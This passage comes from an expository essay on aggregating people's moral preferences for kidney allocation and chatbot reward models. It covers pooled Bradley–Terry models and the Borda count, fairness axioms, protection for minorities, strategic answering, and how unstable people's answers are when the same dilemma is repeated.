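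But the theorem doesn't determine the members' weights. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide that person's weight by ten, the group's preferences stay the same. So someone has to choose a common unit of utility. One option is to measure utility against the noise in each person's answers, which favours people who answer predictably. Another is to give each person's favourite option one point and their least favourite zero. In the example, this second scale makes both groups' preferences equally strong, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

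It is also unclear what the strength of a moral preference measures. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. The information is a small nuisance to them, but poorer students may need it to afford college. It seems right to give the minority's preference more weight in this case, because we can see what each side stands to lose.

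Most people who answer a survey about who should get a kidney are not patients who need one. If one respondent feels ten times as strongly as another that a drinker should go without, this may reflect conviction or anger, and the first respondent is no worse off than the second if the drinker gets the kidney. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". So a pooled model that doesn't choose the option with the highest mean utility hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and to judge it we need to know what it chooses instead.

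### A pooled model counts Borda points

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. In pooled data, this includes who is answering. They prove that if every pair of options comes up equally often and each option has its own utility, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count.

The reason is fairly simple. If an option wins more comparisons than the model predicts, raising its utility improves the fit. If it wins fewer, lowering its utility does. At the best fit, every option's predicted wins therefore match its actual wins. An option with a higher utility also has more predicted wins, so ranking the options by utility is the same as ranking them by wins. And when people answer consistently, each win is a Borda point. (Many fits include a penalty on large utilities, which doesn't change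 the order.)

This can give a different winner from both majority voting and mean utility, even when those two agree:

| | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for 40% of people | Mean utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **6.0** | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | **70%** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A has by far the highest mean. But B wins more comparisons than A, because everyone prefers B to C. The pooled model therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, when 60% choose A.

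If the researcher leaves C out of the survey, A comes first. If the researcher adds several patients who are nearly identical to C, B's lead grows. So which patients are in the survey can decide who comes first, even if none of the extra patients could win. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 remedy that changes how much each comparison counts in the fit so that near-copies no longer have this effect.

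The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues meets the conditions of the theorem, so their system in effect used a Borda count, although Noothigattu and colleagues criticised it for involving no vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by mean utility when people's utilities scatter around the mean independently and in the same way for every option, as they would if the differences between people were just noise. The two rankings can differ when some options divide people and others don't. The Borda count replaces a person's utility for an option with the share of options that this person likes less. In the table, the majority's utility is 1 for B and 10 for A, but A is only one place above B in their ranking.

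### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since D gets more points than C if everyone prefers D. A model that has to score options by their features may fail to rank D above C even then.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models whose utility is a weighted sum of features, fitted to people whose own preferences also have this form. They test the fitting method against two axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable way of combining preferences should meet:

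- **Pareto optimality.** The combined ranking respects unanimous preferences, as in Arrow's theorem.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the combined ranking is that one.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model can violate both. This example simplifies the case in their proof and uses invented patients. Suppose 80% of people favour younger patients and those who have waited longer, and count one year of waiting as much as five years of age. The other 20% always choose the older patient and ignore waiting time.

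| | Age | Years waiting | Rank for the 80% | Rank for the 20% | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.70 |
| Patient B | 60 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Patient C | 70 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Patient D | 71 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers D to C. The majority does because three months of waiting outweigh one year of age, and the minority does because D is older. But if everyone compares every pair, the fitted model puts C slightly ahead.

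The older patients have waited less. The minority chooses C over A because of age, but the model has only one weight for each feature, so fitting it to that choice also lowers the weight on waiting. In the fitted model, a year of waiting is worth only two and a half years of age, and it would have to be worth more than four to put D ahead.

The margin in this example is tiny, and unanimity will be rare among thousands of participants, but the same distortion can affect pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Collecting more answers doesn't help, since the example already assumes that everybody answers every question. Switching to the Thurstone–Mosteller model doesn't help either, because the theorem covers any method that minimises a convex penalty for disagreeing with people's choices, apart from a few degenerate penalties.

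Ge and colleagues prove that penalising the model only for disagreeing with majorities restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No rule that produces feature weights using only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality, because such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous preference from a bare majority.

Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, counts majority wins, as Copeland's rule does, and discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It gives first place to the option with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights can put first, then fills each later place in the same way. In the example, it ranks the patients A, B, D, C. It satisfies both axioms, and an option that a majority ranks first always wins.

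This protects majorities and unanimous groups, but not the 20%, whose preferences prevail only where the others share them. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing methods. The rule also determines only the order of the patients in the survey. Usually many sets of weights produce that order, and they may rank the next patient who joins the list differently.

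### Making hidden differences visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model learn a distribution of utilities for each option, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, instead of a single number:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

An option that wins about half of its comparisons against both popular and unpopular opponents gets a large standard deviation, which is a sign that people disagree about it. Detecting this disagreement requires many options. With only A and B, as in the opening example, we learn only that the fraction in the formula equals 0.25, which fits a small difference in means with little disagreement as well as a large difference with a lot of disagreement. The method isn't meant to recover how strongly people feel and can't do so.

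They tried it on a dataset for training chatbots, in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The models did not get to know which criterion a person had used. As a test, they took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
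|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness choices only | 4% | 50% |
| Both, one utility per answer | 25% | 68% |
| Both, distribution, using the mean | 32% | 66% |
| Both, distribution, using the lowest 1% | 13% | 66% |

The last two rows come from a version that gives each answer a probability for each of several utility levels. Judging each answer by the low end of its distribution reduced the problem by ruling out answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. Learning the distributions without this step did not reduce it.

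This caution makes sense for a chatbot, which can usually give a different answer that nobody objects to. But a kidney has to go to someone. Judging patients by the low end of their distributions would favour patients whom people agree about, so a patient could lose out simply for being controversial.

AllotNet, the humanitarian aid model, is another response to hidden differences. It mixes eight sets of weights according to each person's background. Nowak cites the Borda result as the reason for this design and argues that a single utility function for many cultures could represent a rule that none of them holds.

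The design keeps minority views visible as long as they correlate with people's recorded backgrounds. It still hides the difference between two people who have the same recorded background but opposite views. The model may also assign someone the typical views of people with similar backgrounds.

In simulations, AllotNet passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had specified in advance, though Nowak concedes that two are weaker than their titles suggest. AllotNet may need more real data than the planned study will provide. Nowak cites a rule of thumb of 50 observations per weight in a neural network, and one component of AllotNet has 2,353 weights, so it would need almost 120,000 answers. Nowak expects several thousand comparisons from each part of the study's sample. Outsiders can't yet judge the seven moral criteria, because Nowak is withholding their names until 2030 so that future participants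 don't learn how the survey scores them.

Even with a perfect description of the eight types, an aid agency would still have to decide what to do when the types disagree. In AllotNet's design, the model only ranks households for review and never rejects one, while people set the priorities and make the final decisions.

### What averaging does to a minority

Noothigattu and colleagues model each person separately before averaging the weights. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) ask how often a minority gets its way under this method.

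They imagine two groups, each with one set of weights that all its members share. Both sets have the same length, so nobody feels more strongly than anyone else. The differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of cases on which the groups disagree is then proportional to the angle between their weights. If the weights are at a right angle, for example, the groups disagree half the time.

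A minority of 30% might hope to win 30% of the disputes. From the geometry of this model, we can calculate how many it wins when the weights are averaged:

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| one third | 28% |
| one half | 26% |
| two thirds | 21% |
| five sixths | 13% |

The more the groups disagree, the further the minority's share of wins falls below its share of the population. If they disagree about everything, their weights point in opposite directions, so the average points the same way as the majority's weights and the minority never wins. Averaging is therefore roughly proportional when the groups are similar, but it gets closer to majority rule as they disagree more, which is when the minority most needs protection.

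### People who answer strategically

So far we have assumed that everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues also consider what happens when each group reports whatever weights bring the average closest to its true preferences.

If the minority exaggerates, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction, and because it has more members, it can always bring the average back to exactly what it wants. With a 30% minority, the process can settle with the minority reporting weights at a right angle to the majority's true weights and the majority reporting weights tilted about 25 degrees the other way. The average then equals the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30% minority, there is no stable outcome if the groups disagree on more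 than about 86% of cases.

This model describes a worst case, because its groups know each other's size and report their weights directly. Visitors to the Moral Machine clicked through 13 dilemmas and had little reason to think that any car would follow their answers. The incentive to cheat would be much greater if people knew that their answers would set the priorities of a real kidney exchange. Cheating might also be easier than the model allows, because averaging fitted weights favours predictable people. Someone could gain influence just by applying a simple rule without exception.

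Pooling the answers doesn't remove the incentive. In the example with patients A, B and C, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's share of wins would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 60%.

Some methods resist strategic answers. One takes the median of everyone's weights separately for each feature. But with two uniform groups, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another method picks a person at random and follows their preference, which resembles how Freedman's kidney exchange draws its weights. Nobody can gain by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. Feffer and colleagues report the standard objection that this leaves too much to chance, particularly for momentous decisions. They doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting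 values, and suggest that people also discuss their differences.

### Taking turns

A machine that decides many cases can give a minority its share of the decisions without a lottery. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters study rules that keep track of who got their way in earlier decisions.

The Method of Equal Shares is one of them. Every voter starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each decision has a price equal to the number of voters divided by the number of decisions. An option's supporters split its price equally, and the rule picks the option that costs each supporter the least. Suppose ten voters make ten decisions, so each decision costs one unit. Six voters always want one kind of option and four always want another. The six each pay a sixth of a unit per decision and win the first six decisions, which uses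 up their money. The other four voters then win the remaining four decisions.

If these voters had the utilities from the opening example, the average per decision would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.96, well above the 0.6 from always following the majority but below the 4.0 from always following the minority. The rule uses no information about how strongly people feel.

Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on the Moral Machine data, with one model for each of 197 countries. They generated 100 decisions with 100 options each and used each country's model to vote for its favourite. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from each country. In 84% of decisions, this combined model chose the option with the most supporters, as a simple vote count would. Training on equal amounts of data from every country therefore mostly reproduced the largest group's choices instead of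 blending the countries' views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly between countries, and the least satisfied quarter did better.

The test used options selected for strong disagreement among the countries. With options drawn at random, the countries mostly agreed, so there was less to repair. The test also treats each country as one voter regardless of population, and it still leaves out minority views within a country.

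Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule can be fully proof against strategic voting. The rule with the strongest guarantees also requires knowing every case in advance, which is impossible for a car or a hospital. Another rule, Sequential Phragmén, decides cases as they arrive but has weaker guarantees for groups that agree only some of the time.

A more basic objection to using the rule for kidneys is that two patients with identical records, each facing an identical rival, could get different decisions because the minority's turn came up in between. That may be acceptable when a university department rotates hiring among research fields, one of the applications the paper suggests, but it's harder to explain to a patient. Proportionality also gives every view a share of the decisions, however bad the view is. If 10% of participants would always deny a kidney to people with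 a criminal record, the rule lets them decide about one case in ten.

### Limiting how badly anyone does

Wojtowicz and colleagues define a system's impact as the average amount by which its choices shift each feature, compared with tossing a coin. If one patient in every pair had one more dependent than the other, and the system always chose that patient, its impact on dependents would be +0.5. Multiplying the impact on each feature by the weight a person gives that feature, then adding up the results, shows how much better or worse the system is than a coin toss by that person's standards.

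Suppose a pooled Bradley–Terry model chooses at random according to its own probabilities, on new cases like those in the survey. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its impact is then the same as if a randomly chosen participant decided each case. In the opening example, it would choose B 40% of the time. Much of the minority's loss therefore comes from always picking the option with the higher probability.

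They also show how to guarantee everyone a minimum. The designer sets a floor for each person and looks for the impact with the highest total utility that respects all the floors. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The extra weight depends on how badly the system would treat them without this protection.

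The opening example shows how a floor can reduce the average gain. Choosing B every time gives the minority 5 points more than a coin toss and the majority 0.5 points less, an average gain of 1.7. If nobody may lose more than 0.25 points, the system can choose B only 75% of the time, and the average gain halves to 0.85. If nobody may do worse than with a coin toss, the system has to toss a coin. Compromise is easier across many different cases, since each group can give way on the ones it cares less about.

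Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Maximising total utility, using a pooled model and choosing a participant at random each left some of them worse off than a coin toss. The floors prevented this, but stricter floors lowered the average. Most of that drop came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences, which made everyone else worse off.

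A floor at the level of a coin toss doesn't require comparing people's utilities, because multiplying someone's weights by ten doesn't change whether their utility is above zero. The total that the system maximises still depends on such comparisons. In the kidney data, participants differed mostly in the size of their weights and less in the direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this as disagreement about the magnitude of preferences, but it may largely mean that some people answered more predictably than others.

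The floors protect only the people who answered the survey, and "harm" means that the decisions go against their preferences. A patient who never gets a kidney has no such protection unless the designer adds a floor for them. Someone who exaggerates how much they disagree may also get extra weight. The paper's proofs that participants can't gain by lying cover choosing a participant at random and certain kinds of vote on each case, but not floors.

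### Ruling out what people won't accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options a society should accept at all, and leave the final choice for later. Voters rank the options and say which ones they approve of. The simplest rule accepts every option that at least half of the voters approve of.

That rule treats 40 voters who mildly disapprove of an option for unrelated reasons the same as 40 who all consider it one of the worst. The disapproval veto core gives a united minority veto power in proportion to its size. For example, a group with 20% of the voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer the same set of options to it, and that set contains more than 80% of all options.

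A small group can't block much this way, and an option that almost nobody approves of can survive if its opponents don't agree on what would be better. The approval-weighted veto core therefore compares the size of the group with the number of people who approve of the option, which lets a majority block any option it disapproves of. If 30 voters out of 100 object and the other 70 approve, the group's power is 30/70, so it can block options in roughly the bottom 43% of its ranking instead of the bottom 30%.

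Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 301 people's preferences about kidney allocation, using 60 random sets of 100 patients. In 37 of the 60 sets, the simple majority rule accepted at least one patient whom a minority should have been able to block. The disapproval veto core prevented this, but in a typical set it accepted a patient with an approval rate of only about 8%. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems. On the Moral Machine data, where the voters were countries and the options were whole policies for cars, the majority rule never violated the minority's veto.

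The kidney test is less informative than it appears from these numbers, because the data contain no approvals. Dong and colleagues counted a patient as approved if the participant's weights gave that patient a positive utility. But the weights only describe how patients compare with one another. If we count age from 50 instead of zero, every comparison stays the same, but different patients may have positive utility. Anyone using the method in practice would have to ask people what they find acceptable, because choosing between two patients doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

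It would probably also have to ask about policies instead of patients. Letting a group of survey participants rule out a policy that ignores waiting time seems reasonable, but letting them rule out a particular kind of patient looks more like discrimination than consent. Dong and colleagues assume that everyone answers truthfully and leave strategic behaviour to future work, but a group that wants to block a policy would have a reason to rank it lower than the group thinks it belongs.

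## What if the same person answers the same dilemma differently?

Voting rules and averages require one ranking or one set of weights for each person. But people sometimes answer the same dilemma differently when they see it twice, and then someone has to decide which answer counts.

### How often do people change their answers?

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people changed their answers in their two kidney surveys, the second of which used more complicated cases. Both surveys repeated six pairs of patients in every session. People departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on average when a pair divided the participants, and hardly ever when a pair had a widely shared answer. They changed their answers more often when they found a pair difficult and when they took longer to decide.

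*Moral Change or Noise?*, the larger follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, began with 1,410 people. Only 404 of them completed at least three sessions with all attention checks passed, and 132 completed five. A session took about 22 minutes, and the next one followed roughly two days later. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so each participant judged them between six and ten times. These are two of the six:

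| | Easier pair: A | Easier pair: B | Harder pair: A | Harder pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks per day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | morbidly obese | normal | normal | underweight |
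| Chance of rejection | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the easier pair, only the years of life gained favour patient A. In the harder pair, four features favour patient A and four favour patient B. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs and was lower for pairs with few trade-offs. The pairs on which individuals changed their answers were also the ones on which participants disagreed with each other.

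These percentages represent more inconsistency than they seem to. Instability here is how often someone departs from their own more frequent answer. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer 66% of the time on average, so their instability would be 34%, not 50%. An instability of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin. Instability in the general public may be higher, because people who stay for three sessions and pass every check are probably more careful than most.

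Psychologists have found similar instability in other moral judgements. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which a character can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Helzer and colleagues had found the same correlation earlier. Questionnaires about general moral principles and moral reasoning have retest correlations from 0.44 to 0.82, so judgements about sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable.

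Because a correlation doesn't show how many people changed sides, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also counted reversals. On average, 14% of participants switched between "should" and "should not", with a range from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The reversals were fairly large, averaging 3.6 points on the scale. A little over half of the participants reversed at least one judgement, but few reversed more than two. Because the reversals were spread across many people, they are hard to remove by screening out a few careless participants.

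The 14% isn't comparable with the kidney figures, because it measures how often answers reversed between two occasions, while the kidney figures measure how often people depart from their usual answer. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time gives the same answer twice 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time, so an instability of 14% in the kidney surveys corresponds to a reversal rate of up to 24%. Participants in the sacrificial dilemmas could also choose the midpoint of the scale, and about 11% moved onto it or off it. If they had been forced to pick a side and half of them had switched, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. People may therefore reverse their answers about as often in one kind of dilemma as in the other.

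Experts change their minds too. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that when experts scored proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although the others moved by just one point.

### Do the underlying preferences drift?

A person could contradict themselves now and then while their values stay the same. To see whether the values change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to a person's 60 answers from each session. They then scored how much any two of that person's models agreed, beyond chance, on 10,000 random pairs of patients. For example, if two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7.

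Models from two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were. Sixty answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so two models would differ somewhat even if the person's weights didn't change. But this sampling error should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight, so it can't explain the decline. Some of the drift is probably real, though it is small, with a rank correlation of only −0.12 between time and agreement.

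Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their repeated answers were and once by how stable their models were:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How the fitted models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then relied on fewer |
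| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with large shifts in their importance |

They suggest three mechanisms. People with stable answers came to rely increasingly on the feature they considered most important. People with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features in much the same way, so their answers could change when the options were nearly balanced. People who were unstable on both measures may have treated every case afresh or answered more randomly, and this group also decided faster than the people with unstable answers and stable models.

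For this last group, the largest of the four, random answering could explain most of the evidence. Noisy answers produce noisy models, which would explain why the two kinds of instability have a correlation of 0.65. Noise also spreads the fitted weights over features that played no part in the decision, which makes a person's reasoning look more complex than it is. The measure of how far a model has shifted adds up squared changes from session to session, so it can only grow, and its growth over time is not evidence of drift. Comparing its size between groups can still be informative.

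Random errors have their greatest effect on close calls, so we should expect someone with fixed values who makes random errors to be less consistent on difficult pairs. Keswani and colleagues found that people were less stable on pairs they found difficult, when they used more features, and when they took longer. They conclude that instability is not just random noise, but noise alone could explain the link with difficulty.

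### What a random utility model does with a contradiction

Suppose a person sees the same two patients ten times and chooses A six times. The Bradley–Terry model that fits these answers best puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. If ten people each answer once and six of them choose A, the pooled model also puts A ahead by 0.41 points. The same gap can stand for very different situations:

| What lies behind the 60% | Best prediction for the next answer |
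|---|---|
| One person is torn and answers A, B, A, A, B, A, B, A, A, B | A, which will be right 60% of the time |
| One person changed their mind for good after six answers | B, almost certainly |
| One person always picks the patient on the left | Whoever is on the left |
| Six people always choose A and four always choose B | It depends on who is answering |

A prediction of 60% for A is appropriate only for someone who is torn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for people who rate chatbots' answers in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training a model on it can be reasonable. But random utility models don't distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or someone whose answers depend on wording or order. One participant in their data rated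 the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and a model that averages these ratings learns nothing about the participant's values.

The Bradley–Terry model also treats every contradiction as a sign that the two options are close in utility. Someone with firm views who clicks at random on one question in ten will pick the wrong patient 5% of the time, even when the choice is obvious. A 95% preference corresponds to a utility gap of 2.9 points, so fitting these slips requires smaller weights on everything, which makes a careless person with firm views look like a person with weaker ones.

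The kidney data suggest that closeness explains only part of the inconsistency. The regression by Keswani and colleagues predicts that someone who uses four features equally would give their usual answer about 72% to 80% of the time on a pair that their own fitted model rates as a tie. Tossing a coin would give 62% to 66% over the same number of repetitions. A straight-line regression may be inaccurate at this extreme, but the gap probably arises because the person's fitted model, which is linear, misses part of their rule, so a pair it rates as a tie may not be a tie for them.

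### A ceiling on accuracy

If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, a model that sees only the two patients can predict their answer to that pair correctly at most 86% of the time. This limit is consistent with the accuracies of about 90% that Cousins and colleagues reported. They had removed the repeated pairs, and the randomly drawn pairs that remained were presumably easier on average.

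The accuracy ceiling depends on the model's inputs. For the person who changed their mind after six answers, the ceiling is 60% if the inputs describe only the patients, and 100% if they also include when the person gave each answer. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses "irreducible error" for the error that remains under the best possible rule for a given set of inputs. The paper scores a model by the share of the possible improvement over a naive guess that it achieves. If guessing gets 50%, the ceiling is 86% and a model gets 80%, the model has gained 30 of 36 possible points, so its score is 83%. This score is more informative than raw accuracy because it shows how much a better model could still improve predictions from the same inputs.

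The stability scores in the kidney surveys put the ceiling on prediction accuracy too high, especially for people who waver a lot. If someone answers the same dilemma six times by tossing a coin, their more frequent answer will make up 66% of the total on average, but nobody can predict their next answer with more than 50% accuracy.

Another common benchmark underestimates how accurate a model can be. Researchers who build "digital twins", models that imitate one particular person, often divide a model's accuracy by how well the person reproduces their own answers later. A score of 1.0 means that the model matches the person's own consistency (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, participants matched their earlier answers with an average accuracy of 82%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins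 reach 72%, or 88% of that benchmark.

But a model can predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time matches their earlier answer only 76% of the time, because either answer can be the unusual one. A model that always predicts the usual answer is right 86% of the time, so it scores 1.13 (0.86 divided by 0.76). A model that scores 1.0 may therefore still have room to improve.

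Models also made more errors when predicting people whose answers were unstable. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model with a neural network as its utility function on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 0.16 higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was only 0.05 for GPT-2, an early language model that they fine-tuned on half of everybody's answers.

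Despite that smaller gap, GPT-2 had a higher error rate than the individual models in all four groups. It learned from everyone's answers together, so it could not learn each stable person's own rule. It even did slightly worse for the most stable group than for the two mixed groups.

Part of the 0.16 reflects the lower ceiling for unstable people, which no change of model would remove. Another part may come from models becoming outdated, since those trained on a single session generally got worse over time for the least stable group. With a model from the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training added about 3 percentage points to the error rate. But the most and least stable groups already differed by about 10 points at the start, so wavering seems to matter more than drift, at least over the week or so that the survey lasted.

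### Five remedies

Suppose a person judges the same pair in ten sessions and chooses A, A, A, A, B, A, A, B, B, B. The possible remedies lead to different models of this person:

| Remedy | What the model learns from the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Treat the changes as noise | The person chooses A with probability 60% |
| Keep only pairs with the same answer at least 80% of the time | Nothing |
| Give each answer 0.8 times the weight of the one after it | The person chooses B with probability 62% |
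| Show the person the contradiction | Whatever the person then decides |
| Ask for reasons | It depends on the reasons |

The standard models already **treat changes as noise**, and repeating the question makes this work better. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers matches it 95% of the time. For someone who gives it only 60% of the time, three answers raise this to just 65%, so repetition helps least when the person is nearly undecided. The approach also assumes that a fixed preference lies behind the answers and that errors are independent. If the person in the example changed their mind after the seventh session, giving more weight to their old answers makes the model worse.

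**Keeping only stable answers** gives cleaner data. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it only slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models. This may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a kidney exchange also has to decide the difficult cases, which are the ones where it needs a model of people's preferences.

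Filtering out inconsistent people can also change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues studied people who rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this difference as the effect of filtering, but removing half of the raters moves the overall average by only about half that much. The difference could mean that careful people see more harm. It could also be partly an effect of the scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves.

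In the kidney survey, too, the people with the most stable answers tended to rely on few features. But when Keswani and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much each feature had influenced them, these people still reported several. The models fitted to their answers matched their reports less well than was the case for people with unstable answers. The difference was borderline and did not appear when participants ranked the features instead. Still, it is a reason not to treat stability as proof that an answer expresses someone's values. Someone who always chooses the patient with more dependents will give very stable answers, whether they are following a considered principle or trying to finish sooner.

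**Favouring recent answers** makes sense if people work out what they think as they go along. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that later judgements can account for consequences and long-term goals that an immediate reaction misses. But this argument relies partly on people learning how things turned out. Participants in a kidney survey never find out what happened to the patients, so they have more practice by their fifth session but no new facts.

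This remedy also makes estimates less precise. If each session counts half as much as the next, five sessions of 60 answers give about as much precision as 169 equally weighted answers, rather than 300. That loss has no benefit for anyone whose preferences didn't change.

**Showing people their contradictions** leaves the decision to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest this for people who deliberate at length over each case and keep using many features. But it may push people to be consistent for its own sake. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that most of us forgive someone who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but not someone who changes their view of capital punishment overnight without a reason. A person who sees that they gave the kidney to A on Monday and to B on Wednesday may adopt a rule just to avoid looking arbitrary.

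People are also poor at recognising their own choices. To test for this "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap a participant's choice for the option they rejected and see whether the participant notices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who compared chatbot answers did not detect such swaps. If the same is true of kidney choices, the answer a survey presents as someone's earlier view could influence their next answer. The paper recommends checking for consistency and having people state their criteria before they choose.

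**Asking for reasons** could show whether someone misread a table or changed their principles, which their choices alone can't show. But it can also change their answers. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who think about their reasons before judging a moral dilemma give more weight to moral norms, such as the prohibition on killing. A survey that asks for reasons therefore measures the judgements people make when they think about their reasons. Those may be the judgements we want for kidney allocation, but using them needs to be justified.

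### Is a changed answer an error or a second thought?

The best direct evidence on this question comes from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who brought back 241 of their participants for a third round to test whether people had changed their minds for reasons.

People who reversed a judgement between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again, with odds about five times as high. If they had changed their minds, the new judgements should have lasted. People who scored higher on open-minded or reflective thinking were not clearly more likely to change their judgements. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and they accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds.

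This is fairly strong evidence that most short-term reversals don't come from reasoning, though some may. A few people who reconsidered could easily be hidden among the many who go back and forth, and people's reports about why they changed their minds are not very reliable.

Keswani and colleagues are more open to the possibility that people improve. They discuss the participants who gradually relied on fewer features. The early answers are the better guide if these people were tired and ignored information to save effort, but the later answers are better if they were working out what matters to them. The choices look the same either way, which the paper calls a fundamental limitation of learning from choices alone.

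The simplification continued from one session to the next, which fits learning better than ordinary tiredness. Tiredness should build up during a session and be gone two days later, whereas learning should carry over. Boredom with the whole survey would carry over too, though, so the timing doesn't settle whether people were learning.

The person may also have no settled preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference only when asked for it, based on whatever seems important at that moment. Someone may also waver because their values conflict, in which case neither answer is a mistake. For such a person, neither answer reveals a true preference, so choosing a remedy means deciding how to treat people who have not made up their minds.

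Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are more sceptical. If someone judges the same act right one week and wrong the next, at least one judgement is mistaken. When another person disagrees with us, we can sometimes dismiss them as less competent or less well informed, but here the same person made both judgements. Unless we know that something distorted one of them, we have no reason to trust either. They add that decisions about life and death call for more reliability than most. This argument is weaker for the kidney surveys, which ask people to pick one patient even if they think either choice would be acceptable. Someone who thinks so can pick A one day and B the next without contradicting themselves.

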